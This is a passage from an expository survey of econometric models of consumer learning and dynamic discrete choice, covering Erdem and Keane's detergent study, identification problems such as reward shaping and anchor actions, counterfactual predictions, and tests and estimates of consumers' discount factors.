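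Lin, Zhang and Hauser (2014), in *Learning from Experience, Simply*, instead propose that shoppers actually use index rules, since few people could solve the full problem in their heads. In simulations, shoppers following such a rule did nearly as well as optimal planners. The rule also explained real diaper purchases as well as an approximately optimal solution did, and better than myopic learning. The analyst can again treat beliefs as unobserved by averaging over signals. But if the simple rule and the optimal plan explain purchases equally well, the fit does not show which one shoppers use.

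Ching, Erdem and Keane (2014) avoid solving the planning problem by replacing the future term in each V with a flexible function of the state variables. They estimate the function's coefficients along with the household's preferences. This takes much less computing and requires fewer assumptions about how people form expectations. But the function describes how people valued the future in the conditions that produced the data, so it may not hold under a new policy.

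Neural networks can be used in a similar way to Keane and Wolpin's regression. Rawat and Rust describe training a network to predict the value of a state by adjusting it until its predictions for today and tomorrow are nearly consistent at a sample of states. A network may need far fewer parameters than a table has entries, but the training can settle on a poor solution. When β is close to 1, the predictions can also be nearly consistent but far from the true values. If β is 0.995 and the network overstates every value by 100, its predictions are inconsistent by only 0.5. However, an equal error in every value doesn't change what the household buys.

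### Methods that need to see the state

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller (1993) found a way to avoid solving the planning problem repeatedly. As in an ordinary logit model, the log of the odds of choosing one option over another gives the difference in their value. Analysts can therefore calculate that difference, including the future payoffs people expect, from how often people in a given state choose each option. In Rust's example, the share of engines replaced at each mileage shows how much more or less replacing an engine is worth than keeping it.

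The analyst first estimates these shares, known as *conditional choice probabilities*. They describe how people will behave in every state, so the analyst can use them to simulate many possible futures and add up the utility in each, without working out the best choices. The analyst then finds the preferences for which the observed choices make sense given those futures. Britton and Waltmann note that the approach generally requires the random part of utility to be additive, which excludes many models of careers.

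In learning models, a more basic obstacle is that households with identical purchase records can hold different beliefs about quality. Suppose two households have each used one box of B. The lucky one now perceives B's quality as 1.47, and the unlucky one perceives it as 0.53. If both are myopic, the first buys B 62% of the time and the second 38%. An analyst who groups households by purchase record puts them together and finds that B's share is 50%. The log of the odds is then zero, as if both households considered the brands equally good, although neither does.

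Most recent work on faster estimation builds on Hotz and Miller's approach or has the same data requirement. *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (Adusumilli and Eckardt, 2019) uses a technique from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The technique estimates the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state, so it can handle many continuous state variables.

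Khwaja and Srivastava (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Computationally Efficient Conditional Choice Simulation Estimation*, use the same idea to update more values from each simulated path. The older method simulates a long path and uses it to update only the value of the starting state. Their method updates the value of every state along the path, so the paths can be much shorter. In tests on simulated data with about 5.77 million states, it was 6 to 14 times faster.

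Oğuz and Bray represent utility with a neural network, so the analyst doesn't have to decide in advance how variables such as price and income combine. With older estimators, the computer would have to solve a planning problem before each adjustment to the network. Oğuz and Bray's estimator does nearly all of that work once, at the start, which cuts the time between adjustments from hours to seconds. Trying 1,000 different starting points, a sensible precaution with neural networks, takes only 7.7 times as long as trying one.

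van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, address a different weakness of flexible models, which is that they usually come without valid confidence intervals. Their method provides them for quantities such as the value a person would get from following a different policy, provided the analyst knows the discount factor.

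All four methods assume that the analyst sees the state, apart from shocks that are independent from one period to the next. An unseen belief violates this assumption because it persists and depends on earlier choices. Khwaja and Srivastava say their method can be combined with an existing technique for sorting people into hidden types. That helps with lasting differences in taste, but a belief can take any value and changes with each box.

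The obstacle disappears if the analyst sees the same signals as the person who is learning. Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2024), in *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, study settings such as careers, where workers learn about their abilities from wages that the analyst also sees. If workers started out knowing nothing that the analyst doesn't, those with the same record of jobs and wages have no hidden information about their abilities. The analyst can then compare them directly, without assuming that they update as Bayesians. If workers also had private knowledge at the start, the choice probabilities are hidden again, and Bunting and colleagues recover them by assuming that the unknown part of ability and the shocks to wages are normally distributed. Supermarket scanner data lack the signals that consumers learn from, because they record that a household bought detergent but not how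 clean the clothes came out.

### Purchases made before the data begin

Most households in a panel have been buying detergent for years when the panel starts. Those purchases have shaped their beliefs, but the analyst has no record of what they bought. Economists call this the *initial-conditions problem*.

Suppose one household used ten boxes of B before the panel began and now puts B's quality at 1.75, while another has never tried it and still expects 0.5. If both are myopic, the first will start by buying B 68% of the time and the second 38%. An analyst who assumes that both start at 0.5 sees one household buying B repeatedly and the other mostly buying A. The model's estimates may then exaggerate how much people learn from each box in order to fit this quick divergence. Ching and colleagues say that ignoring initial conditions usually leads to overstating the effect of past purchases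 on present ones.

In principle, the analyst can solve this problem by averaging over all the histories a household might have had before the panel, just as they average over unseen signals, but this is rarely feasible. Erdem and Keane had three years of purchases, so they used the first two to estimate what each household believed at the start of the third, and estimated the model on the third year alone. This is an approximation, since households had also bought detergent before the first year.

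Keane argues that the problem is usually minor in scanner data, because the panels are long and the starting point matters less as purchases accumulate. This argument is more convincing for households that keep trying different brands than for a household that gave up on B before the panel began, because a longer panel would only add more purchases of A. Studying new products partly solves the problem, because no household can have used a brand before its launch.

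### The detergent study

Erdem and Keane's households lived in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, and the records of their liquid detergent purchases run from 1986 to 1988. The estimates use only the last 51 weeks, when meters on the households' televisions recorded which advertisements they were exposed to. The sample is 167 households that met criteria such as having a working meter. Three of the seven brands were launched during the study period, which helped because households then differed in how familiar they were with each brand. Erdem and Keane set the model's final period at week 100, about a year after the data end.

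Some parameters were difficult to estimate, so Erdem and Keane fixed the weekly discount factor at 0.995. They couldn't determine from the purchases what households expected of a brand before trying it, so they set the initial perceived quality of every brand to the average true quality of all seven. They also assumed that households were equally uncertain about each brand at the start, because allowing for differences did not significantly improve the fit.

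Setting initial perceived quality this way assumes that households' expectations are right on average. In the running example, it would put B's initial perceived quality at 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, when shoppers really expect 0.5. A myopic model would then predict an initial share of 62% for B instead of 38%. To match the low early sales, other estimates would have to change, perhaps to higher risk aversion among shoppers or lower quality for B. The study therefore cannot show whether shoppers are generally too pessimistic about new brands.

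Erdem and Keane compared their model with a myopic version and with a descriptive model similar to one that Peter Guadagni and John Little published in 1983. The descriptive model predicts purchases from price, from a "loyalty" variable that averages the household's past purchases, and from a similar average of past advertisements. Both averages give recent events more weight. Erdem and Keane scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which falls as a model fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter, so a lower score is better.

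| Model | Parameters | Bayesian information criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive loyalty model | 15 | 7531 |
| Myopic learning | 15 | 7384 |
| Forward-looking learning | 16 | 7378 |

Replacing the loyalty variable with learning improves the criterion by 147, and adding foresight improves it by only another 6. According to *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, the formulas derived from learning also better predicted purchases outside the estimation sample. So the evidence that past experience affects purchases roughly as it would for a Bayesian learner is much stronger than the evidence that consumers plan ahead, at least when learning is compared with this one descriptive model.

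The models also gave different results for advertising. In the descriptive model, advertising had no significant effect on which brand people bought. The learning model has no single coefficient that measures the effect, so it was visible only in the Surf simulation, where raising weekly exposure from 23% to 70% took seven or eight months to make a substantial difference.

Ching and colleagues think the descriptive model missed this because its weighted average emphasises recent advertisements, which do little by themselves. Suppose each week counts for 80% as much as the week after it. An advertisement from four months ago then has only about 2% of the weight of one from this week. In the learning model, both count equally because the household never forgets. The learning model's better fit partly supports this treatment. But if households do forget, the model will overstate how much the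 effect of advertising can build up, and a firm that relied on it might expect too much from a long campaign.

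## Establishing which preferences and beliefs the choices identify

Erdem and Keane set the discount factor and households' starting opinions of each brand by assumption because they could not estimate them from a year of detergent purchases. More purchases might have determined some of these values, but no number of purchases would determine the others. Economists say that data *identify* a parameter if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it.

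Ching and colleagues point out that economists use "identification" in two senses. In the narrow sense, the analyst takes the learning model as given and asks whether the purchases determine its parameters. In the broad sense, the analyst asks which of the model's assumptions the data could replace. A proof of non-parametric identification assumes some parts of a model and shows that the data then determine another part. Ching and colleagues add that many researchers misread such proofs as showing that no model is needed.

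### What experienced buyers reveal

Some households have used every brand so often that they have nothing left to learn. Their choice today won't change what they know tomorrow, so the expected value of future purchases is the same for every brand and cancels out of the comparison. Their choices then follow an ordinary logit model. That model doesn't contain their beliefs before trying the brands, the discount factor, or the noise in what they learn from use and advertisements, so no number of purchases by these households can identify any of these.

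An informed shopper's choices don't identify risk aversion either, though this is less obvious. In Erdem and Keane's quadratic formula, such a shopper values quality Q at w(Q − r·Q²), apart from a penalty for variation between boxes that is the same for every brand. Suppose w = 1 and brand A has a quality of 1. A risk-neutral shopper values B by 1 more than A if B's quality is 2, and a risk-averse shopper with r = 0.1 does so if B's quality is 2.55. Both buy B 73% of the time, so an analyst who doesn't know the scale of quality in advance cannot tell them apart.

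That scale is a convention. If both shoppers are risk-neutral, doubling every quality and halving w leaves w·Q unchanged for every brand, so their purchases stay the same. Erdem and Keane therefore set the quality of one brand to 1 and measured the others against it. Ching and colleagues note that setting it to 0 would not have separated w from quality, because 0 times any weight is still 0. The analyst could instead fix w, as the running example does. Once the scale is fixed, experienced buyers' choices show how much better one brand is than another and how much price matters.

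### What newcomers add

Everything else has to be inferred from the choices of people who know less. Suppose shoppers are myopic and risk-neutral, and A is worth 1. Experienced buyers choose B 73% of the time, so B is worth 2. Households that have never used B choose it 38% of the time, so they expect it to be worth 0.5. A one-week discount leads some of these households to try a box, and afterwards they buy B half the time at the usual price. Their average estimate of B's worth must have risen to 1, so one box closed a third of the gap between 0.5 and 2. By the updating formula, the variance of a signal must be twice the variance of the prior.

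These averages identify only the ratio of the prior variance to the signal variance. A prior variance of 1 with a signal variance of 2 fits them, and so does 0.25 with 0.5. To choose between the two, the analyst has to look at how much households differ after the same number of boxes. The standard deviation of opinions after one box is 0.47 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. Nobody records opinions, but a wider spread means that more households return to B repeatedly while others abandon it.

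Comparing newcomers with experienced buyers can mislead, since a household that has used ten boxes of B may have bought them because it liked B all along. Ching and colleagues consider advertising exposure and prices more plausible sources of variation in what households know, because a household has little control over either.

They argue that newcomers also reveal risk aversion. Experienced buyers have already revealed w, so if two households differ in how unsure they are about B, the difference in their purchases shows how much uncertainty bothers them. But a newcomer may also be pessimistic about B, and in some versions of the model no purchase can separate pessimism from caution. Take the utility function without a peak, under which shoppers compare equally variable brands by m − (r/2)v. Substituting the updating formulas gives

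m − (r/2)v = v × [(m₀ − (r/2)v₀)/v₀ + N·x̄/σ²]

The right-hand side is the quality a risk-neutral shopper would perceive after starting with an expectation of m₀ − (r/2)v₀. For example, if v₀ is 1 and r is 0.6, a myopic shopper who initially expects B to be worth 0.8 makes the same choices, after any series of boxes, as a risk-neutral shopper who initially expects 0.5.

Foresight would in principle distinguish caution from low expectations as reasons for avoiding an unfamiliar brand, because the gain from trying it depends on what the shopper expects to learn. Quadratic utility also distinguishes them, but only through the curvature of a formula the analyst chose. Erdem and Keane assumed that households' expectations are right on average, so their model has to attribute most reluctance to try unfamiliar brands to caution.

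### The same choice from a taste and from a mistake

Two myopic shoppers have never used B. One knows that it would be worth only 0.5 to them, perhaps because they dislike the smell. B would be worth 2 to the other, who wrongly expects 0.5. Each has a 38% chance of buying B on the first trip, so an observer cannot use that choice to tell them apart.

The two shoppers' choices diverge with experience. The first shopper's boxes average 0.5, as expected, and after ten boxes this shopper still buys B 38% of the time. The second shopper's boxes average 2, and after ten boxes this shopper buys B 68% of the time.

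All of this depends on the second shopper trying B. In the running example that happens soon, since fewer than 1% of such shoppers would make ten purchases without trying it. But if choice precision were 10 instead of 1, a shopper who thought B worse by 0.5 would buy it only 0.7% of the time, and about 71% of these shoppers would make fifty purchases without trying it. The records of those who never try B look exactly like those of people who dislike it. Observing more purchases of A doesn't help the analyst distinguish the two groups, however many households are observed, and a wrong guess about why a shopper avoids B misstates its value by 1.5. The analyst would need other evidence, such as the shoppers' own statements about what they expect.

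Trying B may not be enough either, because a strongly held belief can look much like a taste for years. If the second shopper's prior variance were 0.05 instead of 1, ten good boxes would raise perceived quality only to 0.8, and this shopper would still buy B just 45% of the time.

Even a gap between the two shoppers is evidence of learning only if the analyst has already restricted how tastes can vary. Gary Chamberlain showed in 1984 that, in models of choices like these, flexible enough hidden differences between people can always reproduce an apparent effect of past purchases on present ones. Ching and colleagues conclude that no test can establish learning, or distinguish it from other explanations such as habit, without assumptions about the form each takes. They argue that this problem applies to every non-linear dynamic model and so isn't a special weakness of learning models. In their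 view, a model flexible enough to avoid it would be merely descriptive.

### Ten probabilities for 211 unknowns

Similar limits apply to any sequence of choices, even without learning. In the general model, a person in some *state* takes an *action*, receives a *reward* (the machine-learning term for utility in one period) and moves to another state with some probability. As before, the log odds of choosing one action over another in state s give only the difference between their long-run values, where V(s, a) is the value of action a. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour therefore does not reveal how much of V comes from today's reward and how much from what the person expects later.

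If a consumer chooses between 2 actions in each of 10 states, the analyst observes 10 independent probabilities, one for each state, because the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 1. There are 211 unknowns: the discount factor, 10 rewards, and 200 beliefs about how likely each action is to lead from each state to each possible next state. The beliefs for each action in each state must add up to 1, which removes only 20 unknowns and leaves 191. This count assumes that the reward for one action in each state is already known. Otherwise there would be 10 more unknowns.

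*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that, even when people's beliefs are correct, an analyst who wants to infer rewards from choices must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random taste shocks, and the current and future value of one reference action. Only one set of rewards for the other actions then fits the data, but a different set would fit equally well if the analyst fixed these differently.

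### A second reward that fits just as well

Suppose the analyst knows β, the distribution of the shocks and the true chances of moving between states. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are still 20 rewards to infer from 10 probabilities. The ambiguity that remains has a simple form. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

R*(s, a) = R(s, a) + β·E[h(next state)] − h(s)

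Adding β·E[h(next state)] − h(s) to the reward does not change behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof, which starts by supposing that the new reward lowers the value of every state s by h(s). The lower value of the next state then cancels the β·E[h(next state)] term, so V(s, a) falls by h(s) for every action a. The differences between actions stay the same, and so do the choices. Since every action in state s loses h(s), the value of the state also falls by h(s), as supposed.

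Machine-learning researchers call this change *reward shaping*. Kang adds that when β and the probabilities of moving between states are fixed, two rewards can produce the same choices only if they differ by such a change.

Suppose the maker of B runs a club. Anyone who buys B is a member until they next buy A. A shopper who knows both brands and has β = 0.9 buys B 73% of the time, whether or not they are a member. The obvious explanation is that A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and membership is worth nothing.

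Setting h to −1 for members and 0 for everyone else gives another explanation. Non-members now get 1 from A and 1.1 from B, and members get an extra 1 from either. This shopper only slightly prefers B but enjoys being a member. Buying B gives 0.1 more today than buying A, plus a membership worth 1 tomorrow, or 0.9 after discounting. B is therefore still ahead by 1, and its share is still 73%.

If the maker closes the club, B's share stays at 73% under the first explanation and falls to 52% under the second. Nothing in the earlier purchases shows which to expect.

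Shaping can also make a desire for information look like a taste. In an extreme case described by Rawat and Rust, the analyst sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. This reward always fits perfectly, and every state then has the same value, so the future is irrelevant. A shopper who buys an unfamiliar brand to learn about it would appear simply to enjoy buying unfamiliar brands.

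### Ways to choose among the rewards

Many analysts begin with *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They can then estimate those probabilities from the data, which removes 200 unknowns. In the running example, this assumption would lead them to misread the shopper's mistaken belief about B as a dislike of B.

Magnac and Thesmar make the assumption themselves but call it quite strong. They note that if everyone in the same state made the same choice, people could not acquire such beliefs just by observing results, because nobody would see the results of the other options. They avoid this problem by assuming that taste shocks are independent over time, so that people in the same state make different choices and can learn from each other's results. A shopper who never tries B can learn about it this way only if they hear about other people's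 experience of B and that experience is a good guide to their own.

An analyst can also work in the opposite direction, from known rewards to beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. Similarly, an analyst who somehow knew that B was worth 2 to a shopper could infer from the 38% that the shopper expected 0.5.

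Another common remedy is an *anchor action*, whose reward the analyst treats as known in every state. Suppose the analyst of the club assumes that A is always worth 1. If people choose A less often in some state, the alternative must be more attractive there, so the rate at which they choose A shows how valuable the state is:

value of state = reward for A + β × expected value of next state − ln P(A)

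The shopper chooses A 27% of the time in both states, so −ln P(A) is 1.31. Solving the equation gives each state a value of 23.1, which implies that B has a reward of 2. This calculation yields the first explanation of the club only because the anchor rules out the second, in which members get a reward of 2 from A.

Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right, because an anchor doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can reproduce in the original conditions, but it does pick one reward out of many, and the prediction for a closed club depends on which one. Anchors are most credible when the analyst knows something about the anchored option. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which the anchor was a payoff of zero for stopping reading. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is also enough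 to know the average reward over several actions in each state, which an analyst might get from separate data.

An assumption about functional form can also rule out the second explanation. If the analyst assumes that the reward depends only on the brand, membership cannot matter in itself. This is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that a variable affects one part of the model but not another. Here, current membership affects future membership but not today's reward.

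Assuming the wrong form for the reward also gives a unique answer. One machine-learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is designed to learn the reward separately from the shaping term. Kang shows that it succeeds only under demanding conditions, including that the true reward depends only on the state and that the outcome of each action is certain. In the club example, a state-only reward could depend on membership but not on the brand. It would fit the 73% perfectly by making membership worth 1.11, and would predict that B's share falls to 50% when the club closes. If the shopper really likes B better, the share stays at 73%.

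The remaining remedy is to observe the same people in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that this identifies the reward, up to a constant, if the chances of moving between states differ enough between the environments. Closing the club for a month would show which explanation was right, if shoppers' tastes stayed the same and they knew it had closed. If they didn't know, they would go on buying B 73% of the time under either explanation. When people are still learning, a change in the environment may also change their beliefs, so the analyst has to establish what they know in each environment.

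### Which predictions survive

An analyst may not need to know the reward exactly to make predictions about new conditions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study when every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. In the club example, this is true for some changes but not others.

| Change | B's share if only the brand matters | B's share if membership matters |
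|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A coupon makes A worth 0.5 more | 62% | 62% |
| The reward for buying B halves | 50% | 56% for non-members, 43% for members |
| The club closes | 73% | 52% |

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an analyst can always predict behaviour after a fixed amount is added to a reward, as with the coupon. The analyst can generally also predict behaviour after an option is removed from the menu. Predictions still work after an option is added if its reward is a weighted average of existing ones, as with a mixed pack worth the average of A and B. They generally fail for percentage changes, because the analyst has to know the size of a reward to work out half of it. They also generally fail for changes in how actions lead to later states, and when one group is given another's rewards.

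Their simulation of firms entering and leaving a market shows how large the resulting errors can be. Researchers rarely have data on what a firm pays to enter or recovers when it closes, so they usually set entry costs, closing values or fixed running costs to zero. If they wrongly set running costs to zero, staying in business looks very profitable, and estimated entry costs and closing values must be high to explain why more firms don't enter and stay. The model still fits the firms' behaviour perfectly, but because its entry costs are too high, it exaggerates how much a subsidy covering a percentage of those costs would affect turnover and welfare. Setting closing values to zero instead makes estimated entry costs too low, sometimes negative, and the predicted effect of the subsidy may go in the wrong direction.

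Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier study had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero, and they rejected that assumption using land resale prices. Models with and without the assumption gave the same prediction for how land use responds to a lasting change in crop returns. For an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, the models predicted changes in opposite directions.

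Parametric assumptions can identify some predictions that the data alone cannot. Several published studies predict what would happen if market conditions became more volatile, which changes the chances of moving between states. Without a functional form for rewards, the data would not determine the answer. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the data usually do determine it under the forms those studies assumed, so the prediction's accuracy depends on whether the assumed form is right. They also show that being able to predict behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for measuring a policy's effect on welfare.

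Van der Laan and colleagues (2026) show that an analyst can compare two rules for making choices without knowing the reward, by using the logarithm of each action's probability instead. In the club example, always buying B is better than always buying A by 10 in total, whether the analyst uses the rewards from either explanation or the logarithm. The calculations differ once the club closes, because the result holds only for the original β and the original chances of moving between states. The analyst can use the same method to predict how people would behave with fewer options, and how much they would gain or lose compared with their present behaviour.

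When the data don't determine a single value for a prediction, the analyst can still report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, show how to calculate the narrowest range consistent with the data and the assumptions, such as a range for a policy's average welfare effect.

In a learning model, the state includes what the shopper believes, so any policy that affects how people learn changes the chances of moving between states. Shoppers' choices would be enough to predict the effect of a coupon of fixed value, but not the effect of a label that tells shoppers how good B is or a rule that makes advertisements more accurate. Learning models are most useful for studying policies like the label and the rule. The proofs may not cover even the coupon, because, like the faster estimation methods, they do not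 allow for hidden beliefs that keep changing.

### When the likelihood is nearly flat

A parameter that unlimited data would identify may still be impossible to estimate from the data at hand. Econometricians call such identification *fragile*. The likelihood has a unique maximum but is so flat around it that very different parameter values fit almost equally well.

In the running example, myopic, risk-neutral households that have each used ten boxes of B, with quality averaging 2, perceive its quality as 1.75 and buy it 67.9% of the time. Suppose the households had instead started out far more pessimistic, expecting −1, but learned faster because the variance of a signal equaled the variance of the prior instead of being twice as large. After the same ten boxes, they would perceive B's quality as 1.73 and buy it 67.4% of the time. An analyst would need about 35,000 purchases to detect such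 a small difference reliably. With 1,000 purchases, replacing the true parameters with the wrong ones lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.06 on average, while the usual threshold for rejecting a value is a drop of about 2.

About fifteen first purchases would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of household, since they buy B 38% and 12% of the time before they have tried it. The three launches during Erdem and Keane's study gave them some purchases of this kind, but too few to determine the starting opinion.

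Fixing a parameter makes the remaining estimates look more precise, because their standard errors no longer reflect uncertainty about it. A sensible check is to fix it at several values, re-estimate the model at each and see which conclusions change. In the panel of experienced households, forecasts of their own purchases would barely change. But a firm that used the model to plan B's launch in a new city could expect to win 38% or 12% of first purchases, depending on the value it had fixed.

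## Testing whether consumers look ahead

Erdem and Keane assumed a value for the discount factor, but how an analyst should interpret a trial purchase depends on that value. Suppose shoppers who have never used brand B buy it half the time when it has the same price as A. A myopic model implies that they expect B to be as good as A, while a forward-looking model allows that they expect its utility to be 0.5 lower and buy it partly to learn about it. If the maker announced that B would be withdrawn for good next week, learning about it would become useless. B's share this week would then stay at 50% if shoppers expected it to be as good as A, but fall to 38% if they had been buying it partly to learn.

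### The evidence from detergent

Ching and colleagues report that when Erdem and Keane tried to estimate the weekly discount factor from detergent purchases, they got 1.001 with a standard error of 0.02, and so fixed it at 0.995. That standard error leaves the annual discount factor very uncertain, because the weekly factor compounds over 52 weeks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.962 to 1.040 a week. At the lower end, utility a year away counts for 13% as much as utility today, and at the upper end for nearly eight times as much. At 0.995 it counts for 77%. Even if an analyst rules out weekly values above 1, the annual figure could be anywhere between 13% and 100%.

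This interval makes the evidence against myopia look stronger than it is. Zero is 50 standard errors away, so if the standard error were a good guide all the way down to zero, raising β from 0 to 0.995 would improve the log-likelihood by over 1,000 points. It improves it by only 6. A standard error only describes how quickly the fit worsens near the best estimate, and a weekly discount factor has most of its effect near 1. Cutting it from 0.995 to 0.95 already reduces the combined weight of the next fifty weeks by 60%. The direct comparison with the myopic model is therefore the better evidence. Ching and colleagues call the 6-point improvement significant, and it exceeds the usual threshold of about 2. But with some 8,500 household-weeks in the sample, a small error elsewhere in the model could produce a gain of that size.

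Such weak evidence doesn't show that detergent buyers are short-sighted, because in a mature market short-sighted and forward-looking buyers behave almost identically. With one more purchase left, looking ahead raised a newcomer's chance of buying B from 37.8% to 38.6%. For a household that has already used ten boxes, it raises the chance only from 67.92% to 67.95%, and an analyst would need millions of purchases to detect the difference.

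Even people who had never used a detergent brand had little to learn from trying it. In Erdem and Keane's estimates, the first use of a brand removes only about 11% of the buyer's initial perception variance, compared with a third in the running example. Ching and colleagues expect forward-looking models to do better in markets where buyers start out knowing less.

### Replacing the plan with a flexible function

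The flexible function that Ching, Erdem and Keane put in place of the future term also provides a test for foresight. In this method, which John Geweke and Michael Keane proposed in 2000, the value of buying brand j is

V_j = expected utility of j now + F(state after buying j; π)

where F is the flexible function and π stands for its coefficients. If every coefficient is zero, the household behaves myopically. Because the method doesn't assume that people plan well, it can also detect foresight in people who plan badly.

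In earlier applications to work and to laboratory experiments, researchers could see at least part of the current payoff, such as a wage, and so could separate it from the future. Purchase records don't show current utility, so the analyst needs something that affects F but not utility today. Ching and colleagues found it in the learning model itself. Today's utility depends on how unsure the shopper is before using the box, while the future depends on how unsure they will be afterwards. Shoppers cannot expect a box to change their opinion of B on average, and it teaches them nothing about other brands. With a suitably simple F, almost everything in it is therefore the same whether they buy B or buy nothing, and only one term remains:

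F(buy B) − F(buy nothing) = (π₀ + π₁m) × Δv

Here m is B's perceived quality and Δv is how much one more box would reduce its perception variance. In the running example, Δv is 0.33 for the first box, 0.05 for the fifth and 0.01 for the eleventh. The appeal B gains from curiosity should therefore be greatest when B is new and fade quickly, whereas a liking for B would last.

Caution about an unfamiliar brand fades too, but more slowly. After four boxes, perception variance is a third of its original level, while Δv is a seventh. The test uses this difference to separate curiosity from risk aversion, so it is reliable only if the assumed formula for current utility is accurate. It also cannot distinguish shoppers who want the information from those who simply enjoy trying new things.

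The method cannot recover β because F already includes it. If information from the first box adds 0.3 to B's appeal, the information could be worth 0.3 in later purchases with a β of 1, or 0.6 with a β of 0.5. The analyst would still have to solve the planning problem to find out what the information is worth.

### First-time parents

Ching, Erdem and Keane applied the method to diaper purchases by first-time parents. The Nielsen records do not include births, so the researchers selected households that bought no diapers for a long time and then bought them often. The resulting sample has 91 households and 4,588 weekly observations, and may include some parents with older children.

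The model also allows for diapers stocked at home, using weeks since the last purchase as a stand-in. Some versions add a first stage in which parents may not think about diapers at all in a given week. The table compares four versions. The fourth column, calculated from the estimates, gives the share of a parent's initial perception variance that the first use of a brand removes.

| Version | Log-likelihood | Weight on price | Variance removed by first use | Highest estimated quality |
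|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | −3,601 | 0.010 | 41% | Luvs |
| Forward-looking | −3,584 | 0.054 | 10% | Luvs |
| Myopic, with inattentive weeks | −3,563 | 0.003 | 25% | Luvs |
| Forward-looking, with inattentive weeks | −3,521 | 0.083 | 3% | Store brand |

In the model without inattentive weeks, letting parents look ahead improves the log-likelihood by 17 points but needs eight more parameters, and the Bayesian information criterion gets worse by 34. When the model includes inattentive weeks, the gain is 43 points and the criterion improves by 18. Ching and colleagues argue that parents cannot plan a trial in a week when they aren't thinking about diapers, so assuming they plan every week makes their foresight harder to detect. They suggest that this is why earlier studies found so little foresight. Either inattention or the lack of anything to learn could explain why the gain for detergent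 was only 6 points, and that result cannot show which explanation is right.

Babies need fewer diapers as they grow, so purchases would become rarer over the same months in which Δv shrinks, and the effect of one could be mistaken for the effect of the other. The versions with inattentive weeks guard against this by letting attention depend on the time since the first purchase. Foresight improves the fit more in those versions, which is reassuring. But the sample has only 91 households, and the study warns against generalising to other products.

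Stocks mainly affected whether parents considered buying diapers, which they were more likely to do the longer it had been since their last purchase. This does not show whether parents planned their stocks. A full cupboard affects utility today, because it takes up space, as well as utility in the future, and the model combines both effects in a single coefficient.

The table also shows how much the estimated preferences depend on the answer. Luvs is the best brand in three versions and the worst in the fourth, although the fourth version's quality estimates are close together relative to their standard errors. The weight on price is indistinguishable from zero in one version and highly significant in another. A firm choosing a price, or anyone asking what parents want from a diaper, would draw different conclusions from the same purchases depending on the version.

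### Finding the discount factor

To estimate β itself, the analyst needs the full model and an exclusion restriction, here a variable that changes what people can expect later but not what they enjoy now. In the detergent model, these variables are how much a brand's price varies and how often the brand advertises. A myopic shopper cares only about today's price, while one who looks ahead also cares about the chance of a discount next week.

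Abbring and Daljord (2018) collect several other examples in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Drivers in a reward programme bought petrol more often as they approached a reward, though the points did not change the petrol itself. A student who considers a textbook's expected resale price when buying it is looking ahead, because that price matters only later. Under one American drug-insurance plan, patients paid 25% of their costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and the full cost after that. A patient who cuts back shortly before the limit, late in the year, is also looking ahead.

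One such variable may not be enough to determine β, though researchers often assume it is. Suppose some packs of B carry an offer that gives the buyer a payment worth 1.2 next week and charges a fee worth 1 the week after. The offer adds 1.2β − β² to B's appeal. Among shoppers who know both brands, it raises B's share from 73% to 78%, so the offer must have added 0.27 to B's appeal. But β = 0.3 and β = 0.9 both give 0.27, because a shopper with β = 0.3 cares little about either amount, and for a shopper with β = 0.9 the fee cancels most of the payment.

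Abbring and Daljord prove that, in general, an exclusion restriction narrows β to a finite number of values, leaving aside values very close to 1. In their example, 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. The proof assumes that people's beliefs are correct and that the analyst knows the distribution of the taste shocks and, up to a constant, the utility of one option. The excluded variable must also change either people's choices or what they can expect in the next period.

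A single value is guaranteed in some settings, such as when one option wipes out the effects of past choices, as replacing a bus engine does by resetting the mileage to zero. A second restriction can also help. If the maker of B offered the payment without the fee, B's share would be 80% with β = 0.3 and 89% with β = 0.9.

Another advantage of exclusion restrictions is that data can contradict them. Without one, some set of preferences will fit any choices at any β. If no β fits after the analyst imposes a restriction, an assumption must be wrong. But a false restriction can also fit perfectly and give the wrong β.

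Requiring correct beliefs is a serious restriction when people are still learning. With the payment without the fee, a shopper with β = 0.9 who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the maker will pay behaves exactly like one with β = 0.3 who is sure it will. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs would mistake the first shopper's distrust for impatience.

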